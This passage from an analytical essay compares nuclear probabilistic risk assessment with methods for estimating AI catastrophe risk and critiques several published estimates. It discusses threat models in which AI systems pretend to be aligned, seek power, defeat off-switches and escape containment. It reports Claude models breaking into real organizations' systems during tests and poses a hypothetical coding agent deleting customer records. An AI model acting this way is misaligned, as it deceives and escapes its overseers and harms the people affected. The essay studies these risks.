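| Fukushima as one event | 3 | One in 6,700 | 8% |
| United States only (about 5,000 reactor-years) | 1 | One in 5,000 | 22% |

The record all but refutes WASH-1400 if we count melted cores, but suggests only that it was somewhat optimistic if we count events. Events are the fairer basis for a statistical test, though the number of melted cores is useful for estimating how much damage to expect per reactor-year. Chernobyl also had a design that WASH-1400 does not cover. If we exclude it and the reactor-years of other designs not covered, two events remain, and the chance of seeing at least that many if WASH-1400 were right is about one in five.

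The rate counting every melted core, one in 4,000, is also the upper limit of the range Rasmussen's team gave. The record therefore supports Lewis and colleagues on the central point. The true rate was probably higher than the single figure people quoted, and a wider range would have comfortably included it.

The world's operating record is a weaker check on modern estimates, which are often lower. In its 1990 study of five plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised caution about any core damage frequency below one in 100,000 per reactor per year because of the remaining uncertainties. At that rate, a hundred reactors would average one core melt every 1,000 years, and both the reactors and the analysts' models would change in that time. Operators also change their plants after each accident, so the record comes from plants that no longer exist in the same form.

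### The tsunami at Fukushima

The earthquake of March 11, 2011, cut Fukushima Daiichi's grid power, and the emergency generators started. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded them. In 2002, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had set the highest tsunami to plan for at 5.7 metres. In 2008, TEPCO engineers calculated that a large offshore earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres to the site, but the company did not treat this as a reason for immediate work. Astral Codex Ten reports that managers had rejected a higher sea wall partly because they feared that visible safety measures would make the public think the plant was dangerous.

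An assumption like this can outweigh everything else in a PRA. Suppose a wave high enough to flood all the generators comes once in 1,000 years, and that half the time nobody restores power before the core overheats. The core damage frequency from tsunamis is then 5 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per reactor-year, about 1,300 times the figure in the blackout example. Making each generator ten times as reliable would not change that frequency. An analyst who assumes that no wave can exceed 5.7 metres leaves this contribution out of the total.

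Wellock is sympathetic to the idea that Japan could have prevented the Fukushima accident by taking PRA more seriously. His reviewer is less sure, because a single overwhelming event caused it rather than the accumulation of small failures that PRA is good at finding. But an analyst can enter a tsunami in a PRA as an initiating event and find at once that it disables every generator. This could have shown TEPCO that the plant's safety depended on the height of the wave. A PRA could not have established how high the wave would be, and the frequency of such tsunamis would have been as disputed as that of earthquakes in the eastern United States.

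### When separate teams analyse the same plant

Accidents are too rare to test most estimates against, so researchers have instead asked several teams to analyse the same plant. If the teams' answers differ greatly, most of the answers must be wrong, whatever the true figure is.

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, reviewed three such exercises. The teams used the same source data to estimate the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release, but could choose their own methods. Their estimates often differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and some differed by a factor of a million. Rae and colleagues found no study with a contrary result and concluded that quantitative risk assessment is not accurate enough to establish whether a system meets a numerical safety target.

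The NRC's 1990 study estimated that, for two reactors, the chance of an accident quickly killing an individual was one-tenth of the target limit. That result is reassuring only if the estimate is right to within a factor of ten. If competent teams' estimates can differ by a factor of 1,000, another team could have found that the same reactors exceeded the limit.

The exercises do not measure nuclear PRA directly. The NRC gives its analysts common data, rules for common-cause failures and a manual for estimating human error, which should narrow the spread of their estimates. Even the rival earthquake estimates for Peach Bottom differed by only a factor of 25. But if the manual is wrong, teams that follow it will agree on wrong estimates.

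Rae and colleagues also searched for evidence that such assessments make systems safer, even if the totals are inaccurate. They found very little empirical testing of any kind. Ordinary operation doesn't make up for the lack of testing. If an analyst predicts one accident in a million years, 40 years without an accident at one plant is almost no evidence for the prediction, since a plant with a true rate of one in 1,000 years would have a 96% chance of the same record. Rae and colleagues think risk assessment probably does help engineers, but say nobody has shown it to be worth more than cheaper analyses without numbers.

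Defenders of PRA mostly rely on this more modest benefit. In 2004 George Apostolakis, a prominent risk analyst, answered popular criticism by arguing that putting numbers on accidents helps engineers rank them, combine knowledge from different fields and see where they need more research. Rae and colleagues point out that he did not defend the accuracy of the total. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis committee, makes a stronger claim in Bartel's history. Looking back after 40 years, he thinks that WASH-1400 missed no important accident sequence and got the frequencies "more or less right".

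The NRC's later work suggests that claim is too generous. Its 1990 study lists problems that analysts discovered or came to appreciate only after 1975, including leaking seals on the reactor coolant pumps and dependencies between systems. The Union of Concerned Scientists also argues that risk studies assume plant workers make far fewer mistakes than experience shows. Human error contributed to about 38% of the most significant precursors in the 1982 study, so underestimating it would affect much of the total estimate.

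Astral Codex Ten's reviewer cites safety results rather than predictions. The rate of nuclear "events", mostly small failures, fell by more than a factor of four after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the reviewer credits the industry's adoption of PRA. But regulators and operators made many other changes then, so the decline is only weak evidence for the method. It is consistent with Apostolakis's claim that PRA helps people find things to fix.

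### Which of these checks a premise chain could face

The Lewis committee could hardly follow the calculations in WASH-1400, but anyone can check Carlsmith's by multiplying six probabilities by hand. Rae and colleagues give their lowest quality rating to any assessment whose record is too incomplete for a reader to reconstruct. A reader could reconstruct Carlsmith's multiplication, but not how he got from his reasons to each probability.

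Researchers could start comparing independent teams' estimates now, at little cost. The estimates by Carlsmith's reviewers, who all used his six premises, differ about as much as the most widely spread gas-release results. In a fuller exercise, each team would receive only a definition of catastrophe and choose its own premises, then repeat the task with a common set. The difference between the two rounds would show how much the choice of premises affects the estimates.

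A precursor analysis of an AI incident is feasible when the question is narrow. Suppose the coding agent that changes billing software deletes customer records, the reviewer misses it, and the backup restores everything. The deletion and the reviewer's mistake have already happened, so the chance that this incident would have become a permanent loss is just the chance that the backup would have failed. That is one in 100, provided that the company's tests of the backup are sound.

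Extending this to a global catastrophe is much harder. After Claude models broke into four real organizations' systems during tests, an analyst could have set the probability of the break-ins to one and asked what else would have had to go wrong for a catastrophe to follow. The analyst would need an event tree leading from a break-in to the loss of human control, and the probability that each barrier would fail if the earlier ones had. Nobody has failure records for those barriers, so the analyst would have to guess, as Carlsmith did for his later premises.

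An AI incident can also be harder to interpret than the one at Davis-Besse, where the analyst knew which pumps had stopped and which still had to work. If an AI system stops after a break-in, it may have run into a barrier, or it may not have been trying to go further. In the second case, the incident gives no evidence about whether the remaining barriers would hold. An analyst would need a record of what the system was attempting as well as what it did.

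To estimate a frequency from individual incidents, analysts would also need developers to report incidents under a common definition, along with how much they had used their systems. Otherwise, analysts couldn't tell whether a year with few reports had few incidents or many that went unreported. Minarick and Kukielka worried about gaps in their data even though they had 19,400 reports from an industry required to file them. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis of an AI incident, with an event tree and a conditional probability of catastrophe.

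Forecasters can also score premises as they come true. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that advanced, planning, strategically aware systems would be feasible by 2070, and the superforecasters' median was 80%. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If such systems become feasible by 2070, Carlsmith scores 0.12 and the superforecasters 0.04. If they do not, the scores are 0.42 and 0.64. But because the premise could come true as early as next year and can't be shown false until 2070, early scoring would favour whoever gave the higher probability.

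Even scoring many premises might do little to show which estimates are more accurate. Suppose Carlsmith's first four premises all come true, so that misaligned systems have done more than a trillion dollars of damage. His probabilities gave this a 13.5% chance, and the product of the superforecasters' medians gave it 10.4%. Someone who had trusted both sets of numbers equally would now put 56% of their trust in Carlsmith's, up from 50%. Yet his numbers would then imply a 38% chance of catastrophe, and the superforecasters' would imply 2%. Only the last two premises could show which is closer, and if they came true, people would already have lost control.

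## AI risk analyses built with nuclear methods

Other researchers have built AI risk analyses that use more of the nuclear method than Carlsmith's premise chain does, but most still had to rely on expert opinion for their numbers.

### A fault tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI system significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They considered only systems that start from a "seed AI" and become superintelligent by repeatedly improving themselves. Six conditions must all hold for the top event to occur:

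- Superintelligence of this kind is possible.
- Someone builds a seed AI.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

The top of the tree is therefore a premise chain much like Carlsmith's. Unlike him, Barrett and Baum broke the events down further. For example, the seed AI could have a new design or copy a human brain, and copying a brain would require scanning it, digitizing the scan and running the result. They also added influence diagrams, which show where a decision such as setting up a review board could change the chance of an event.

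Barrett and Baum left their fault tree without probabilities, and the branch on safe goals shows why. It lists three approaches to making goals safe, five ways each could fail, and two periods in which the failure could happen, before or during the system's self-improvement. That makes 30 basic events, all concerning a technology that didn't exist. They wrote that many of the parameters were highly uncertain and that quantifying them rigorously would take significant further research. They thought the tree could still help people see where to intervene and which early events to watch for.

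Barrett and Baum were also unsure about some of the gates. One part of the tree covers four safety measures that can be built into the seed AI before it starts improving itself. The gate is an AND if any one measure is enough for safety, and an OR if all four are necessary. They drew it as "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability. Suppose each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing. The probability that the measures fail to provide safety is then 6% with the AND gate and 94% with the OR gate, and an analyst who thinks the two gates equally likely gets 50%. More data on the individual measures would not narrow that range. A nuclear analyst with the same doubt could simulate the reactor to find out how many pumps it needs.

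### Which average to report

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), by Froolow, a pseudonymous writer with a background in health economics, used Carlsmith's structure but replaced his single numbers with a range of opinions. Froolow entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives. The opinions came from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Froolow based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but assumed that someone would build artificial general intelligence, dropped the 2070 deadline and separated out catastrophes that people order an AI system to cause.

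Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gives 18.7%. Froolow then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, the same kind of repeated random sampling that nuclear analysts use. In each of 5,000 runs, the simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each question and multiplied the six. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of all the runs was 1.6%, which Froolow presented as the best estimate.

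The fall to 1.6% comes from choosing a different average, not from evidence that the risk is lower. When the inputs are independent, the ordinary mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the mean of the simulation runs should still be close to 18.7%. For example, if three equally credible models of the future give a 0.1%, 5% and 40% chance of catastrophe, the mean is 15%, the median is 5% and the geometric mean is 2.7%.

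The arithmetic mean is the right average for someone who has to bet. If three models put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 40%, and 1,000 worlds follow each model, the expected number of catastrophes is 1 + 50 + 400 = 451, or 15% of the 3,000 worlds. If the first model gave 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the expected number would fall only to 450, but the geometric mean would fall from 2.7% to 0.6%. The geometric mean also gives inconsistent answers. The models' survival probabilities are 99.9%, 95% and 60%, and their geometric mean is 83%. The probabilities of catastrophe and survival should add up to 100%, but the geometric means add up to only 86%.

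A geometric mean is easier to defend as a way of combining experts' opinions, and the NRC used one for its panel on pipe breaks. Averaging the odds instead of the probabilities also removes the inconsistency, and gives 3.2% in the example. But Froolow describes the runs as possible worlds, and concludes that we probably live in one where the risk is low. If the runs are possible worlds, the chance of catastrophe has to include the few where the risk is high.

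Froolow took the method from a paper on the Fermi paradox by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is that reasonable estimates imply many alien civilizations, yet we see none. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the galaxy would have ten billion civilizations besides ours or none. The average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance that we were alone. A group of modellers who studied Froolow's result pointed out that the Fermi question is how likely it is that there are no other civilizations, so the shape of the distribution matters. The question about AI is how likely a catastrophe is, and only the mean of the distribution gives that probability.

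These modellers had put Carlsmith's six premises and his reviewers' estimates into Analytica, a program for building visual models. Users can replace any estimate and give some weight to broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of doom have been wrong. The output is again a probability of catastrophe. When the modellers widened the uncertainty around each of Carlsmith's original numbers, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. Rewriting the argument as a list of things that must go right for humanity to survive reverses the effect, so more uncertainty raises the median probability of catastrophe.

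Randomly mixing different people's answers can also understate the average risk if people who give one premise a high probability tend to give the others high probabilities too. Suppose one person gives two premises 10% each and another gives them 90% each. Their totals are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. A simulation that draws each answer separately also pairs 10% with 90%, a combination neither person holds, and its mean is only 25%. Froolow's respondents gave an average of 23.2% when asked directly for the overall risk, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the averages for each premise. This tendency could explain part of that gap.

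Froolow argues more convincingly that the spread matters for research. In the example with three models, a government would prepare very differently for a 0.1% risk than for a 40% risk, so it would be worth paying to find out which estimate was right. Apart from the premise about people ordering a catastrophe, the one that best separated low-risk from high-risk runs in the survey was whether misbehaving AI systems would grow powerful enough to disempower humanity. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about this premise.

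### A narrow interval from wide inputs

A study posted in June 2026 comes closer to the form of a nuclear PRA. It uses a bow-tie diagram, in which a fault tree on the left leads to a central event and an event tree on the right branches out to the consequences. The central event is the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. Six threats can cause it, and each must get past two or three barriers, such as monitoring or international rules. The table shows the study's central inputs and what they imply.

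| Threat | Chance that it arises | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution to the total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself rapidly | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI pretends to be aligned | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its off-switches | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
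| People misuse AI as a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
| **Total** | | | **12.4%** |

The analysts gave every input a low, a central and a high value, and ran 1,000 simulations. The median chance of losing control was 12.8%, slightly above the total in the table because some ranges extend further above the central value than below it. The 90% interval ran from 11.3% to 14.4%.

That interval is very narrow for an event nobody has seen, and far narrower than the input ranges, such as 5% to 15% for the chance that misuse arises. It is narrow because the simulation draws each input separately, so high draws tend to cancel low ones. Suppose six threats each contribute either 1% or 3%, with equal probability. If a separate coin toss decides each contribution, the total falls between 10% and 14% in 78% of cases. If one toss decides all six, the total is always either 6% or 18%, even though our knowledge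 of each threat is the same in both cases.

There is good reason to expect the study's inputs to be correlated. The same barrier, alignment techniques that work on very capable systems, protects against three of the threats and has the same range of failure probabilities for each. Yet the simulation draws that probability separately for each threat, so alignment can work well against self-improvement and badly against deception in the same run. Nuclear software avoids this mistake by drawing one failure probability for a whole group of identical generators.

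The analysts' own sensitivity test shows the effect. When they set all six threat rates together to their low or high values, the total ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. The last two rows of the table extend the test to every input, using the study's ranges.

| How the inputs vary | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| Each drawn separately (90% interval) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| All threat rates at their low or high values | 8.2% to 17.9% |
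| All inputs rise and fall together (90% interval) | 6.4% to 23.5% |
| All inputs at their low or high values | 4.3% to 30.1% |

The true connection between the inputs probably lies somewhere between the first row and the third. More simulations would not help locate it, because they only calculate more precisely what the chosen ranges and rules imply. Even a million runs would leave the interval about three percentage points wide.

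The study also assumes that the barriers fail independently, whereas nuclear analysts use common-cause failure parameters to account for linked failures. An AI system clever enough to disable one off-switch might well disable the next. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the same central inputs would give a 38% chance of losing control. The researchers acknowledge that they ignored such connections and may therefore underestimate correlated failures, but they still treat the narrow interval as a sign that the result is robust.

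They add the six contributions, assuming that the threats are mutually exclusive. The central threat rates imply an 89% chance that exactly one of the six arises. The high ends of the ranges add up to 128%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. An AI system that seeks power may also pretend to be aligned, so the threats surely overlap.

The inputs come from published opinions, often indirectly. For 11 of the 17 barriers on the left of the diagram, the analysts note that no source directly supports the number and that they inferred it. Several inputs draw on overall estimates of AI catastrophe, including Carlsmith's and a survey of AI researchers. The analysts report that their 12.8% agrees with expert estimates, but this is weak confirmation because some of the same estimates helped to set the inputs.

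The right side of the diagram has an arithmetical problem. The analysts report an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if control is lost, and conclude that safeguards would prevent most of the harm. But their formula multiplies the severity by the chance of losing control. The published inputs give about 1.8 with that factor and about 14 without it. The second figure exceeds the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can occur together. The low score is therefore a poor measure of how bad a loss of control would be.

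### Risk levels instead of probabilities

Other analysts assess one AI system at a time, without estimating precise probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces accidents forward from causes and backward from harms, as nuclear analysts do, but doesn't try to calculate risk from the failure rates of components. Engineers know the failure rates of a power grid's generators, lines and breakers, but a neural network doesn't divide into such parts and may fail in ways its designers never considered.

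Their spreadsheet leads assessors through a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. For each, the assessors write scenarios of harm, including harm from the system being very good at something harmful and harm from its mistakes. They then rate each scenario's severity and likelihood. Severity has six levels, from at least one death or $10 million in damage to at least 500 million deaths. Most of the thresholds for deaths come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding, so they are a convention, like the temperature at which nuclear analysts count a core as damaged. Likelihood has nine levels, most of them covering a factor of ten.

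A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. Suppose assessors think there is a 50% chance that a system can help plan an attack, a 10% chance that someone then uses it for one, and a 10% chance that the attack then kills more than 700 people. The product is 0.5%, which falls in the band from one in 1,000 to one in 100. For that severity, the table gives a risk level of 5. The probabilities can come from tests, theory or expert judgment, and the assessors must record which they used and what they assumed.

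Broad bands avoid the false precision of the bow-tie study, since an assessor who is unsure whether the answer is 0.3% or 0.6% gets the same level either way. They also hide large disagreements. For a global catastrophe, every probability above 1% gets a 9, so Carlsmith's 5% and Lifland's 30% would get the same level. The sceptical reviewer's 0.00002% would get a 6, only three levels lower on a ten-level scale, although it differs from Lifland's estimate by a factor of more than a million.

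The final report card takes the highest level among the scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues want to keep averaging from hiding a serious scenario, but their method doesn't account for how risks add up across scenarios. If a system had 50 independent ways of causing a global catastrophe, each with a 0.5% chance, every one would get an 8 and so would the system. But the chance that at least one would occur is 22%, which corresponds to a 9. A nuclear analyst would add up the scenarios' frequencies instead.

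In 2025 the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests. Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether separate teams would give the same system the same level, as others did with the gas-release assessments. The rule that teams settle on the highest well-justified estimate could make their results more alike without making them more accurate.

### From benchmark scores to cyberattacks

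The organization SaferAI narrows the question further by modelling particular kinds of harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that AI companies mostly measure what their models can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate. A model that solves difficult hacking exercises adds little risk if nobody uses it for attacks, or if the likely targets have good defences.

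SaferAI's cyber models supply the missing steps. In the method Jackson and colleagues describe, analysts choose a type of attacker, target and attack, then divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. They estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. Historical data provide a baseline without AI. Experts then look at an AI model's score on a benchmark, such as the hacking tests Cybench and BountyBench, and judge how much a model with that score would raise each estimate.

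A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year. An attack succeeds if the group gets in (20%), avoids detection (30%) and reaches valuable data (50%), and a success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is

200 × 5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 million = $30 million a year.

The experts judge that a new model would raise the three success rates to 30%, 40% and 60%. This would increase the expected damage by $42 million a year, to $72 million. If the model also let each group attack twice as often, the total would be $144 million. Analysts can use these results to see which change matters most, and defenders can use them to decide which step to make harder.

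This has the form of a nuclear event tree. Its initiating event happens often enough to be counted, and its output could be compared with next year's losses. Jackson and colleagues warn that the comparison is difficult in practice because sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did, and databases of security flaws typically don't record whether AI was involved. As more attackers use AI, it also becomes harder to know what the losses would have been without it.

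The weakest step is converting benchmark scores into probabilities. There is no data on how much more often criminals avoid detection when their model scores ten points higher on Cybench, so experts have to estimate it. Few people know enough about both cyberattacks and AI, and SaferAI has also experimented with using language models to simulate experts. Some studies find that simulated experts agree closely with human ones about which risks are larger. But the simulated experts could still be wrong about the size of every risk, since estimates that are always three times too high would correlate perfectly with correct ones. The method also becomes circular if an AI system helps estimate the danger from systems like itself.

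SaferAI's analysts fit a distribution to the experts' answers and use Monte Carlo simulation to find the range of expected damage, so they face the same difficulty as the bow-tie study, which is that the parameters may be related. For example, a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models still treat parameters as independent. Accounting for these relationships quickly becomes laborious, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45.

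### Networks and untested models

In an earlier paper, Jackson and other researchers proposed a Bayesian network for this problem. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI model is highly capable at hacking. If it is, it has an 80% chance of being able to write working malware and an 80% chance of being able to hide it. If it isn't, both chances are 20%. Before any testing, the chance that it can hide malware is 38%. If a test shows that it can write malware, it is probably highly capable, and the chance that it can hide malware rises to 58%. An analysis that treated the two abilities as independent would leave the figure at 38%.

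The proposed network estimates the probability that AI-enabled cyberattacks will exceed a level of harm that a government has declared intolerable. Crossing the threshold could trigger an audit or delay a release. The network includes defences as well as attacks, so it can show whether better security would bring the risk back under the threshold.

The probability tables in a Bayesian network grow quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of them. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who respond to each other.

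Participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling did not agree on which methods, such as fault trees or Bayesian networks, would suit each kind of risk. Many doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile with so little data, because detail can make a guess look like a measurement. They had no standard way to validate a model of a catastrophe that has never happened. An analyst can check whether small changes in the inputs change the conclusions, but a model that passes this check can still be wrong. The bow-tie study's total is stable largely because of an assumption that is probably false.

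One suggestion was to build several models and compare them. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no such track record, and models that rely on the same experts may produce similar results for that reason alone. It could still be useful to find that the models rank safeguards in the same order, even when their total risk estimates differ.

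In 2020 Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox compared ten ways of estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe, from individual opinion to fault trees and Bayesian networks. They judged each method by its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its value for policy and how easily researchers with few resources could use it. They found no single best method, but complained that researchers often relied on poor applications of the existing ones. Seth Baum, co-author of the 2017 fault tree, replied that the easier methods generally give worse results, so better estimates will require more investment. He also argued that decision makers only sometimes need the probability. If two safeguards cost the same and one prevents more harm in every plausible scenario, decision makers can choose that one without knowing how likely the catastrophe is.

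### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, who also co-authored the workshop paper, proposed in May 2026 that analysts report two numbers instead of one. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports an outcome, and plausibility is the share that doesn't contradict it. In his example of a die with three faces hidden, the belief in rolling a star is one in six and the plausibility is four in six, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

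Suppose an analyst judges that 5% of the weight of the evidence points to an AI catastrophe, 60% points against one, and 35% is undecided. The belief is 5%, and the plausibility, which adds the undecided share, is 40%. A second analyst, who has studied the question for longer, assigns 20% for, 75% against and 5% undecided, for a belief of 20% and a plausibility of 25%. If each split the undecided share evenly to get a single number, both would give 22.5%.

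An analyst can also carry the pair of numbers through a chain of premises, multiplying the beliefs together and the plausibilities together if the evidence for each premise is separate. Six premises that each have a belief of 50% and a plausibility of 90% give a belief of 1.6% and a plausibility of 53%. Doubts about different premises don't cancel out and narrow this range, as they do with the interval in the bow-tie study. The weights still come from someone's judgment, and an overconfident analyst can set belief and plausibility too close together.

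A wide range may also leave a decision open. If a government has decided to act on any risk above 10%, it would act on the second analyst's range of 20% to 25%. The first analyst's range of 5% to 40% includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the government has to decide how much risk to accept while it looks for more evidence.
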